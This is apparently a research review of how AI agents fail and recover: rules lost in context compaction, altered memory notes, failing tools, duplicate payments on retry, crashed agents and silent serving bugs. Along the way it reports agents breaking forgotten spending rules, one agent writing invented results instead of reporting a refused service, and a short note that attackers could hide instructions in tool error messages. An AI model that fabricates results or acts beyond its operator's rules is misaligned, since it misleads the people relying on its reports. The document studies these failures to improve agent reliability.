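| Model | No rule given | Rule visible | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
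| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek broke rules in 16 of 27 runs after compaction, compared with 10 of 27 when it had never received the rules. The difference could easily be chance, though Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending request look normal.

The missing rule caused the violations, not the length of the history. GLM-5.1 always obeyed the rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when he put the rule back into the same summary. In a separate check of 81 compacted runs, three judge models found that the rule had survived in 18, and the agent obeyed it in all of them. The agent broke the rule in 40% of the other 63 runs, close to the 47% for agents that never received a rule.

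Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 runs per pair. GLM broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that the model writing the summary drives the failure, not the agent. But the choice of agent also matters, since with summaries from the same source, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of runs and Claude in 33%.

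Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company policies, but by only 6 for safety norms, which models mostly follow without a reminder. A safety test that covers only these norms would therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

When Chen tightened the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four compactions.

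These figures don't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary use, because every test ended with a request to do something forbidden and Chen deliberately set a tight limit on the summary. But the problem isn't limited to his own software. In 20 runs with each of three other tools, DeepSeek broke the rule 65% of the time with a summarising step in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, 95% of the time with the summariser from a related library, LangMem, and every time with a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that drops the oldest messages.

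### How many rules survive a summary

In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) counted surviving rules instead of violations. They asked models to halve the length of each of 20 sets of instructions that developers had written for coding agents and published on GitHub. They told the models to keep every safety rule word for word. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the compaction command of the coding agent Claude Code, kept 53% of the rules after one round and 10% after five.

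Three other models kept 45 to 52% of the rules after one round. (The paper's limitations section gives 19 to 42% for the same test, without explaining the difference.) When the text had to shrink to a tenth of its length, the best of the four kept only 24%. Before counting the rules, Zerhoudi and colleagues cut off any summary that exceeded the length limit, so some of the loss may come from models writing too much rather than leaving rules out.

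The count may also be too high, because a program counted a rule as preserved if its key words were still there. If "ask before paying more than €10,000" became "ask before large payments", the rule could still count as preserved, even though the threshold was lost. Two people checked a sample of results and were stricter than the program. For a method that keeps only the beginning of the text, they judged 41% of the sampled rules intact, while the program had counted 64%.

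Other tests give very different survival rates. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites results from ConPACT, a set of tests in which compaction methods kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints and usually did worse than no compaction. Zahn and Chana placed 20 unusual project rules in an 88-turn conversation and compacted it repeatedly. On average, 91% of the rules survived the first round, 62% the second and 46% the third.

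Zahn and Chana's first round of compression cut the text to about a ninth of its length, yet far more rules survived than when Zerhoudi and colleagues cut theirs in half. This is probably because a long conversation contains plenty of material that a summary can safely omit, while a file of instructions contains very little. Rules therefore have no general survival rate, and an operator would have to measure the rate on the agent's own histories.

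Losing a rule is harder to notice than losing a fact. When Zahn and Chana condensed 2,000 facts to about a thirty-seventh of their length, the model could answer 40% of questions about them. For the other 60%, it said it didn't have the information rather than inventing an answer. But nobody questions an agent about its rules during ordinary work. One of the 20 project rules set the retry limit at seven instead of the usual three. An agent that loses this rule will probably use three, which looks sensible. In the experiment, the model continued confidently and produced work that broke the rules it had lost.

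### False memories

An agent's memory can also contain false text because the agent saved a misreading or a summary changed the meaning. Unlike a flipped bit, this kind of error can occur even when the memory chips work perfectly.

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, examined what happens next. Their agents answered research questions by searching the web, and could save a plan and verified facts as notes. They could also reset their context, which deleted everything except the standing instructions, the question and the notes. Zhu and colleagues took runs that had otherwise succeeded and altered a note by hand at different points:

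- When they altered the plan right after the agent had written it, the agent adopted the false plan and followed it to the end. It had not yet gathered any evidence that could contradict the plan.
- When they altered a fact several steps after the agent had established it, the agent often noticed, because the search results behind the fact were still in its history.
- When they altered a fact that the agent had saved before a reset, the agent never recovered. The reset had deleted the evidence.

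This probe was qualitative, and Zhu and colleagues report neither the number of trials nor detection rates, so their "often" can't be quantified. The pattern is still plausible, since an agent can compare a note only with what is in its context. Their claim that errors after a reset are undetectable in principle is slightly too strong. An agent with a search tool could look the fact up again, and a later result might contradict the note, though the agent has no particular reason to doubt it.

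Resets have benefits, so banning them isn't an obvious solution. On 150 difficult search questions, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 30.7% correctly with the notes and resets and 22.7% without them. In one run without them, the agent settled on the wrong company on its fifth turn and kept searching on that assumption for more than thirty turns. A full history contains the evidence against a mistake, but the agent may not find it among dozens of search results.

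False memories can also arise when software merges older notes. Shah and Kathrotia describe "authority collapse", in which the merged note keeps a claim but loses the limits on its use. For example, if an agent reads in a draft that the company may raise its payment limit to €20,000, and the merged note lists €20,000 as the current limit, the agent treats the proposal as permission. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests by Zhan and colleagues in which this occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system.

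A note can also become false when the facts it records change. If a supplier moves its account to another bank, the old account number in the notes is now wrong. In other tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents that only added notes did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Withdrawing the contradicted notes preserved the agents' accuracy.

### Pinning the rules

The most direct remedy for lost rules is pinning. The software stores the rules separately and inserts them unchanged after every compaction. With pinning, none of Chen's seven models broke a rule. A pinned rule took about 47 tokens, and adding 15 irrelevant rules to the pinned list did no harm.

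Pinning also didn't make the agents overcautious. In 84 runs with permitted requests, such as an email to a colleague, agents completed 99% when the rule was pinned, compared with 90% when it was only somewhere in the history.

Many agents start with a system message containing the operator's standing instructions, and some frameworks already exclude it from compaction. When Chen put a rule there, compaction caused no additional violations. Compaction increased violations by 50 points when the same rule was in a user's message and by 45 points when it was in a saved memory. An operator can therefore protect rules known in advance by putting them in the system message, but a user who adds "ask me first" halfway through a task usually can't put it there.

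Keeping the oldest messages unchanged also prevented violations in Chen's tests, but only because the rule always came at the beginning. This method wouldn't protect an instruction that came later.

The difficult part of pinning is recognising what to pin. Chen's method works only for rules that the software can extract as a quotation, so it doesn't cover constraints that a user implies. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that even explicit constraints can be hard to recognise. In a test set, GPT-5.4-mini identified every rule phrased as a command, but only 62% of rules phrased as plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". About half of the safety sentences they examined from American drug labels are plain statements. Asking the model whether an action could become unsafe if the sentence were missing raised the rate for plain statements to 90%, but the model then missed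 a few commands.

The TypeCompact method sorts each line of an agent's memory into one of five types, keeps rules and procedures word for word, and shortens or drops the rest. It kept 100% of the rules when the text shrank to half its length and 80% when it shrank to a tenth. These scores are partly circular because they count only the rules that its classifier had identified, which are the ones TypeCompact keeps. The reported 96% of rules kept after five rounds is also puzzling. If each round halved the text, about 3% would remain, yet the method had already lost a fifth of the rules at 10%.

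A medical test with known right answers is more informative. In 200 scenarios, the agent had to decide whether a treatment was safe in view of official drug warnings:

| What the agent received | Warnings preserved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 100% | 96.5% |
| TypeCompact | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Beginning of the text only | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 summary | 81.0% | 92.5% |

TypeCompact did better than the ordinary summary, but so did simply cutting off the end of the text. The ordinary summary lost 19% of the warnings, yet accuracy fell by only 4 points, presumably because a model often knows from its training that a drug is dangerous, whereas it can't know a company's spending limit.

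TypeCompact also reports when the pinned rules don't all fit and compaction would be unsafe, an advantage these scores don't measure. The software can then stop or ask for help instead of silently losing rules.

### Sources, raw history and rollback

Pinning a false note would preserve it. To deal with false notes, Zhu and colleagues propose storing a pointer to the evidence with every fact, so that the agent can fetch the evidence again after a reset, but they haven't tested the idea. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, a simpler label recording each source's level of authority eliminated the unauthorised actions. Neither method would correct a fact that the agent had copied accurately from a bad source, but a record of the source would at least show where the mistake came from.

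A pointer is useful only if the evidence it points to still exists. Websites change, so searching again may not return the same page. The software therefore has to keep the raw history, even after it stops sending that history to the model. Storing the text costs much less than sending it to the model at every step, but the text may contain private data that the operator has to protect.

Raw history outside the context window is much less useful for rules than for facts. An agent that needs a missing invoice number can look it up, but one that has lost a spending limit has no reason to search for it. Keeping everything in the window would avoid that problem only until the window is full, and long histories cause other problems. Li and colleagues cite tests by Hadeliya and colleagues in which refusal rates for harmful requests shifted by 30 to 70% in contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

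One compromise is to replace old tool results with placeholders and leave the rest of the history alone. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which this solved as many programming problems as summarising did, at lower cost. Because the software doesn't rewrite the user's messages, a rule that the user typed would remain, but one that the agent had read in a policy document would disappear with the tool result that contained it.

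Rollback returns the agent's memory to an earlier saved state. Unlike pinning, which prevents the loss, it repairs damage that somebody has already noticed. As in training, the operator has to know when the error entered, and going back far enough to remove it also discards the good work done since. If a summary dropped the rule, the saved state must be from before that compaction.

A rollback also has to cover every place that stores the agent's memory. Deleting the last ten messages doesn't remove a false note that the agent saved during them, and the next session may load it again. The key-value cache on the model's server can also retain the deleted text. Shah and Kathrotia cite work by Zhang and Yang, who audited 63 cases in which software had abandoned a line of work but the server had kept the cache from it. In 25 of them, the leftover cache changed a later decision, although the deleted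 text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session's cache open between turns, and some commercial providers don't show customers whether they do this.

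## Failed tools and crashed agents

An agent with an intact memory can still fail because a tool stops working or the program that runs the agent crashes. The damage then depends largely on how the rest of the system responds.

### What breaks in practice

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 fault reports and repairs from 40 popular open-source projects for building or running agents. They analysed a random sample of 385 and sorted the faults by where they occurred:

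| Part of the system | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Packages, platforms, error handling and other infrastructure | 155 | A required package doesn't support Windows, so installation fails |
| Connection to the model, and control loop | 86 | An agent keeps running because its stopping rule is defective |
| Inputs and memory | 67 | A function returns nothing where the next step expects several values |
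| Tools and outside services | 62 | An agent sends a tool its arguments in the wrong structure |

(The published counts add up to 370, not 385.)

Nearly half of the infrastructure faults came from the packages and settings an agent needs. Many of these stop the installation, so they never affect a running service. Others can appear after launch, when outside software changes. For example, an update to OpenAI's client software invalidated a timeout setting that Microsoft's AutoGen framework used, and agents' requests to the model failed. A fault like this lasts until a developer changes the code, so retrying doesn't help. Mismatched data formats were the most common cause overall, at 28%. They arise when a program that expects a strict format receives something else from a model or a tool.

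Another 47 faults were in the error handling. In MindsDB, a tool that connects AI to databases, a defect hid errors that occurred during a deletion. Such defects hide a failure before the model can respond to it.

The sample probably contains too few silent faults, because Shah and colleagues used closed reports and accepted repairs, so somebody had noticed each fault. They also counted reports rather than occurrences, so a bug that thousands of agents hit every day may appear only once. Of the 145 developers they surveyed, 84% said the classification covered the faults they had met, and some suggested adding more faults in coordination between agents.

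### Six ways to respond

Suppose the agent that pays a company's invoices can't reach its exchange-rate server. The agent, or the software around it, can respond in several ways:

| Response | When it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the same call | The fault is temporary | The first call may already have succeeded |
| Use another tool | A working substitute exists | The substitute may return different or older data |
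| Replan | The task can proceed by another route | The new plan may skip a necessary check |
| Give a partial answer that names the gap | Part of the result is useful by itself | The user may overlook the gap |
| Hand over to a person | The agent lacks a permission or some information | Nobody may be available in time |
| Replace the failed part | A program or machine has crashed | The replacement may not know what the old one did |

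To respond well to a failed tool call, an agent needs to know whether the fault is temporary, whether a substitute exists and whether the call changed anything. It can't learn any of this from a message such as "request timed out". If many agents retry at once, they can also cause a retry storm, in which the repeated requests overload the service.

### When every tool fails

Iannillo and colleagues used MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, to test how agents respond to faulty tools. It intercepts calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The program can return an error message, change characters or words in a result, return the wrong type of data, delay the reply by 30 seconds or never reply.

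The study used 25 tasks and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which have about 20 and 120 billion weights. Each model ran in three agent frameworks: the planner from the MCP-Bench benchmark, OpenAI's Agents SDK, and LangChain. Every combination of task, model and framework was repeated three times under each of three conditions, giving 450 runs per condition and 1,350 in total. MCP-Injector introduced faults in one condition, passed everything through unchanged in another, and was absent in the third.

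A language model scored the answers from 0 to 10. Faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23, a loss of 60%. Unfinished runs scored zero, but they account for little of the loss, which was still 57% among tasks that agents finished both with and without faults. In 55 of the 450 runs, no fault occurred, usually because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs, the loss was 67%.

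Under faults, the larger model kept no larger share of its clean score than the smaller one. It also finished fewer runs (91.1% compared with 95.6%), though about half of that gap existed without faults. The estimated difference in retained share has a margin of error of about ±38 percentage points. Agents retained only about 40% of their score overall, so these results are compatible with a substantial difference between the models.

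The way MCP-Injector applied its faults may also explain why model size didn't help. In most runs, it chose one permanent fault at the first tool call and applied it to every later call, whichever tool the agent used. Retrying or switching tools therefore couldn't help, and even a very capable model can't report today's weather without a working tool. Consistent with this, the score fell by 97% on a task about current trends in video games, but by only 19% on unit conversions, which a model can calculate by itself.

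The agents nevertheless called a different tool after 57% of the failed calls. They called the same one again after 21%, and stopped using tools and wrote an answer after 22%. One run called the same failing tool 12 times in a row. Iannillo and colleagues read the larger model's reasoning in the MCP-Bench framework and found no case where it worked out whether a fault was permanent. It usually guessed that the call had the wrong parameters and tried a small variation.

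The framework influenced these choices. MCP-Bench's planner makes a new list of tool calls every round, and it switched tools after 68% of failures. LangChain and OpenAI's SDK end the loop when the model writes text without a tool call, and their agents gave up on tools after 44% and 49% of failures. LangChain's agents lost the fewest points. The planner's agents lost 0.93 points more, but that difference is barely significant, and they also encountered more faults because they made more calls. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call the evidence for a framework effect suggestive.

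### Six kinds of behaviour

Iannillo and colleagues sorted the 450 runs with faults into six classes. Their examples all come from the larger model in LangChain:

| Class | Example | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | After its tool refused access, the agent listed upcoming AI conferences from memory | 9.4 |
| Partial degradation | The agent found some data about fruit and filled the gaps from memory | 1.9 |
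| Graceful degradation | The agent told the user that the map search was unavailable and offered another approach | 0 |
| Tool bypass | The agent converted units from memory without calling the conversion tool | 9.3 |
| Catastrophic completion | The agent apologised for being unable to run the tools for an I Ching reading | 0 |
| Non-completion | The agent kept asking for car prices after repeated refusals, until it ran out of steps | None |

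Partial degradation was the most common class, at 56% of runs. Tool bypass accounted for 6% and non-completion for about 7%.

The class names don't always match the terms used here. An apology for a missing I Ching reading does no harm and makes the failure clear to the user, so it is closer to a safe stop than to a catastrophe. The map agent behaved similarly and also scored zero, yet its run counts as graceful. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring can't distinguish an honest report of a broken tool from a failure to use it.

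The conference answer is more worrying, despite its high score. Iannillo and colleagues judged it accurate, but a model answering from memory would miss any change to conference dates made after its training data ends. A wrong answer would have been a silent failure in a run labelled "unaffected".

In tool bypass, a similar problem, the judge accepted a plausible answer although the agent had no evidence from its tools. Faults didn't cause most of these cases. There were 27 in the runs with faults, but also 21 in the pass-through runs and 16 without MCP-Injector, and 17 of the 27 agents had never called a tool. Answering without tools is fairly harmless when converting miles to kilometres, because the factor never changes, but an agent that treats exchange rates the same way will pay the wrong amounts.

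Agents also look more robust than they are when they get credit for answers with little or no tool evidence. These answers accounted for 16% of the credit for task fulfillment in runs with faults, compared with 5% in the pass-through runs. When Iannillo and colleagues excluded this credit, the loss in task fulfillment rose from 58% to 63%.

These results come from two models of one family, so they don't establish that model size never helps. The fault mixture, drawn from GitHub reports, is 91.3% permanent, and only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired were temporary or intermittent, so the study provides almost no evidence about faults that retrying can fix. In ReliabilityBench, where the injector drew a new fault for each call, agents recovered from most of the explicit errors.

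### How the wording and place of an error change the response

Agents can also retry too little. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gave models errors that each had one right response. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the argument if it was wrong, and stop and tell the user if the service refused permission.

When a tool fails, agent software normally returns the error message in place of the tool's result. When temporary errors appeared this way, five of six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never retried.

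Woo and colleagues then changed how the error reached the model. They added a sentence of guidance, for example that retrying was expected to work, or repeated the error in a separate note. They put this note in a user message and either kept the failed call in the history or removed it. The experiments covered 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the software always chose the highest-scoring token.

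Both the note and the guidance improved the next action in five of the six models in the first experiment. But removing the failed call made Llama models much less likely to stop when they should. When a service refused permission, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message, 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the software kept the failed call and put the note in a new message after it. Stronger wording didn't solve the problem. A smaller Llama model ignored "Do not call any tool again" in all 60 trials, but stopped in 59 of 60 when the instruction came in a new message after the failed call.

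Woo and colleagues also inserted errors into histories from real programming sessions. Keeping the failed call and adding the note raised the share of correct responses by 34 percentage points, to 56% for one model and 58% for another. The histories came from only six sessions, so these percentages are rough.

The guidance states what to do, so these experiments measure whether models follow advice, not whether they can diagnose a fault. In a working system, software has to make the diagnosis. Woo and colleagues wrote rules that classify errors by their wording and tested them on ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures. The rules selected the right guidance for 30% of explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 4% and no guidance for the rest. Even so, the pass rate on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones.

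Software with access to the exact type of each injected fault did better still, by 17 to 19 points, although it put its guidance in the less effective place. Accurate information about the fault may therefore matter more than where the model reads it. A tool's code can often identify why it failed, so its makers could help a great deal by stating in the error message whether a retry makes sense. Neither method had a measurable effect on the 24 tasks that Kraishan had used, perhaps because one better decision seldom changes the end state of a long task.

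In a small test, a programming agent had to fetch data from a service and save a result, but the service refused access. In 12 runs with ordinary error messages, the agent reported the problem 7 times and wrote a file of invented results 5 times. With the added note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing. The test covered six tasks and two models. The runs ended with the report, so they don't show whether a person would have read it in time to take over.

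The note also creates a security risk. It copies text from a tool into a user message, and models tend to give user messages more authority than tool output, so an attacker who controls the tool could hide instructions in an error message.

### When a retry repeats the action

Woo and colleagues didn't measure side effects, and they warn against giving the same retry advice for tools that change something. Suppose the invoice agent asks a bank to pay €1,840. The bank makes the payment, but its reply never arrives. The agent can't distinguish this from a request that never reached the bank. If it retries, the company may pay twice, but if it assumes the payment went through, the supplier may get nothing.

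Retrying is less risky for an idempotent operation, one that has the same effect whether a program performs it once or several times. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but transferring €1,840 isn't. An idempotency key gives a transfer the same protection, provided the bank checks it. The agent's software attaches a unique label to the request and uses the same label for every retry. The bank stores the labels of the payments it has made and doesn't pay again if it receives one of them a second time.

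Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a system that combines such keys with a log. Before sending an action, the system records what it is about to do. After a fault, it asks the outside service whether the action took place, a step called reconciliation. Xu replayed 96 stored model outputs that added alerts, updated support tickets or changed the status of a case, and interrupted them at chosen points. He ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, plus a later set in which the service's reply was late or missing. This table shows the later set's results on Linux, in 100 trials per version:

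| Version | Action repeated | Outcome left uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No keys or reconciliation | 66 | 100 |
| Keys and log, no reconciliation | 0 | 100 |
| Keys, log and reconciliation | 0 | 0 |

In 34 trials without keys, the action still wasn't repeated, because the service changed a case's status only if the case was in the expected state. After the first request changed the status, the service rejected the second. A service can therefore prevent some duplicates with a simple check. In the original trials with crashes and repeated requests, the versions without keys repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases, and the full system never did.

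Xu concludes that preventing duplicates is different from recovering. Even without reconciliation, no action happened twice, but the system couldn't tell whether an unfinished action had happened. This distinction depends partly on the design, because Xu's system reports an unfinished action as uncertain instead of sending it again. If the service stored its reply with the key and returned that reply to any repeated request, an ordinary retry would both prevent the duplicate and resolve the uncertainty.

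The full system processed about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. This slowdown would matter little for most agents, because the median action took about 0.09 seconds longer on Windows, while a language model often needs several seconds for each step. A more serious problem appeared when Xu made the system fail to save its records. It then left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it does not mark an action as complete without a record.

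Xu built both the system and the service it talked to, and the trials reuse only 24 cases, so the perfect scores are mainly evidence that the design works as intended. The trials did not include a live model, and the agents in Iannillo and colleagues' study often changed a parameter slightly before retrying. Xu's system computes the key from an identifier for the action and the content of the request, so if a live model rewrote the request, the key would change and the service could carry out both versions. It is safer to have ordinary software resend the exact request, or to build the key from something stable such as the invoice number.

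Duplicates can also arise without any retry. In one case that Shah and colleagues examined, a configuration error made the Langflow framework run its whole sequence of steps, including the tool calls, several times.

### Replacing a crashed agent

When an agent crashes, another program has to detect the crash and take over. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes a system that does this for teams of agents by giving each agent a proxy, a program that all its messages pass through. If the agent doesn't respond within a set time, the proxy calls a separate "meta-agent", which creates a new agent with a revised description of the same role. The rest of the team keeps working as before.

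The proxy also checks for poor work. It uses a language model to compare an agent's output with what its role requires, from the point of view of the other agents that depend on it. If the output falls short, the agent gets feedback and tries again. After too many failed attempts, the meta-agent replaces the agent.

Lee and colleagues injected three kinds of fault: they terminated agents at random, scrambled the agents' instructions, or scrambled the outputs that agents sent each other. They compared MA-Mesh with several other systems, including the reviewing and challenging agents that Huang and colleagues had designed for teams. All of them used GPT-4.1 mini. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved without faults and with random terminations:

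| Tasks | MA-Mesh, no faults | MA-Mesh, terminations | Reviewers, no faults | Reviewers, terminations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop software | 75.3 | 71.1 | 68.1 | 4.5 |
| Web software | 59.7 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 5.7 |
| General questions with tools | 32.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 14.8 |
| Science questions | 67.7 | 61.9 | 65.2 | 35.4 |

MA-Mesh degraded gracefully, losing between 3 and 6 points, while the teams with reviewers nearly collapsed on the software tasks. Even when Lee and colleagues terminated 60% of the agents, MA-Mesh solved 68% of the desktop tasks and 54% of the web tasks.

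The comparison favors MA-Mesh, however, because a reviewer can correct a bad message but can't restart an agent that has stopped. A fairer baseline would be the same team with a timeout and an automatic restart. Lee and colleagues came closest to testing this when they removed parts of MA-Mesh and injected all three kinds of fault at once. The full system solved 49.8% of the web tasks. It solved 17.6% without the agents' checks on each other's work and 4.1% without agent replacement. Both parts clearly matter when faults combine, but the test didn't measure how well a simple restart would work when agents only crash.

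The proxies detected every terminated agent, which is easy with a timeout, and most agents with scrambled instructions or outputs. The detection score doesn't count healthy agents that the proxies replaced unnecessarily. Such replacements can't have added much cost or time, since MA-Mesh cost $0.17 and took 4.5 minutes on average, compared with $0.20 and 8.3 minutes for the teams with reviewers.

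Lee and colleagues assume that the proxies and the meta-agent never fail. MA-Mesh has no way to replace a crashed meta-agent, and they leave that case to the underlying computing infrastructure.

The tests also provide little evidence about actions left half done. After a timeout, the new agent receives the same request as the old one and starts again, which is fine for writing a program or answering a science question. But if the invoice agent crashes after paying 20 of 50 invoices, its replacement could pay those 20 again. The replacement needs a record that survives the crash, which Schneider included in his definition of a fail-stop processor. Xu's log is such a record. In his trials, the full system recovered correctly in all 300 applicable cases, but in only 200 without the log and its related functions.

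An agent that times out may be slow rather than crashed, so it may still be working when its replacement starts, and both may pay the same invoice. To prevent this, the software has to withdraw the old agent's access to the payment service before the new agent starts.

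## Finding faults that raise no alarm

Operators can detect a crashed agent with a timeout, but a slight decline in the quality of a service's answers is much harder to notice. Language models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones, so the same question gets different answers even when nothing is broken. Users also can't tell whether a poor answer came from a fault or from the model's ordinary limits.

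Agents have the same difficulty with their tools. In Kraishan's tests, they treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The 58.8% figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault. Telling them to check the result after every call did not eliminate the difference between reported errors and plausible wrong values.

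### Three bugs in Claude

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults that degraded the answers of Claude models in August and September 2025.

The first was a routing error. From August 5, some ordinary requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change misrouted more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later requests usually went there too, so some users got many bad answers while others had no trouble. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one misrouted message.

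The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The third fault was in the selection of the next token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different answers for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from the selection. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been masking a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip.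 The bug sometimes caused a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens to return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The errors could also depend on which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug on Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too and switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens.

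### Why the evaluations missed them

Before these incidents, Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tried changes on a small group first. Its engineers think the evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. They also describe the evaluations as too noisy.

Noise can hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose misrouting cut accuracy on the affected requests from 80% to 60%. If it affected 0.8% of requests, average accuracy would fall by 0.16 percentage points, and engineers would need about 500,000 test questions both before and after the change to distinguish the drop from chance. If it affected 16%, the average would fall by 3.2 points, and about 1,250 questions would be enough. An ordinary benchmark could therefore have detected the routing error only near its peak, and only if the test requests took the same route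 as customers' requests.

User complaints were a better signal, but they were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints spiked on August 29, Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change in load balancing. Privacy rules also limited which conversations they could read. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, credits detailed reports from users with helping to isolate the bugs.

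Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service. It also added a test for unexpected characters and promised tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations.

### Further cases in which users noticed first

Seven months later, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent had become worse. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the software around the model. Two of them, a lower default for how long the model reasons and an instruction to write less, worked as intended and so were not faults in the sense used here. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing before broader evaluations revealed a 3% drop on one of them.

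The March 26 change did contain a fault. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change in how the software displayed reasoning hid it in most of Anthropic's own trials. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. When it later had two models review the faulty code along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

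The deletions also invalidated the cached history, which Anthropic believes is why users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Cache use is easier to measure than quality, so an alarm on the share of text served from the cache might have caught the fault earlier.

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Normal variation produces complaints all the time, so an operator can easily dismiss complaints about real faults. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, test every change to the standing instructions on each model, and release risky changes gradually.

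OpenAI had a similar problem when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 is a collection of models, and a router decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers each query. The router broke for part of a day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that some queries didn't reach the reasoning model. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

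Falling back on a fast model can be a sensible way to degrade, but here users had no sign that it was happening. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering. He also announced changes to how the router chooses a model, so the fault may not explain all the complaints.

### Checksums on matrix products

Engineers can catch some hardware errors while a network is still computing its answer. Most of that computation is multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, and a checksum can test each product.

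Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product *AB* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), so its columns add up to 62 and 72. A program can predict these sums without using *AB*. The columns of *A* add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these by *B* gives

4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62

4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

If a faulty chip returns 58 instead of 50, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, and the program detects the error. The program can also predict the row sums of *AB*, which should be 41 and 93, from the row sums of *B*. The second row adds up to 101, so the wrong entry must be in the second row and second column. The program can correct it by subtracting 8.

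The column check doesn't detect a damaged weight. Suppose *B* holds the weights and its 8 has become a 9 in memory. The prediction for the second column is then 4 × 6 + 6 × 9 = 78, and the damaged product also adds up to 78. The row check detects the damage if the program stored the row sums of *B* while the weights were still correct.

Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and columns takes *n*³ multiplications, and predicting the column sums to check the result takes only *n*² more, or about 0.02% when *n* is 4,096. Huang and colleagues point out that the real overhead is higher, because running a language model already involves much waiting for data from memory, and the check requires more data. Engineers would also have to rewrite many GPU programs. Huang and colleagues therefore protected only selected layers.

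Integer addition is exact, so a mismatch in INT8 arithmetic always means an error. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes detecting these errors as adding almost no overhead. It also reports that one flipped high-order bit in a running sum changed the text of 85% of the answers that a medical model had otherwise got right, though a change in text doesn't always make an answer wrong.

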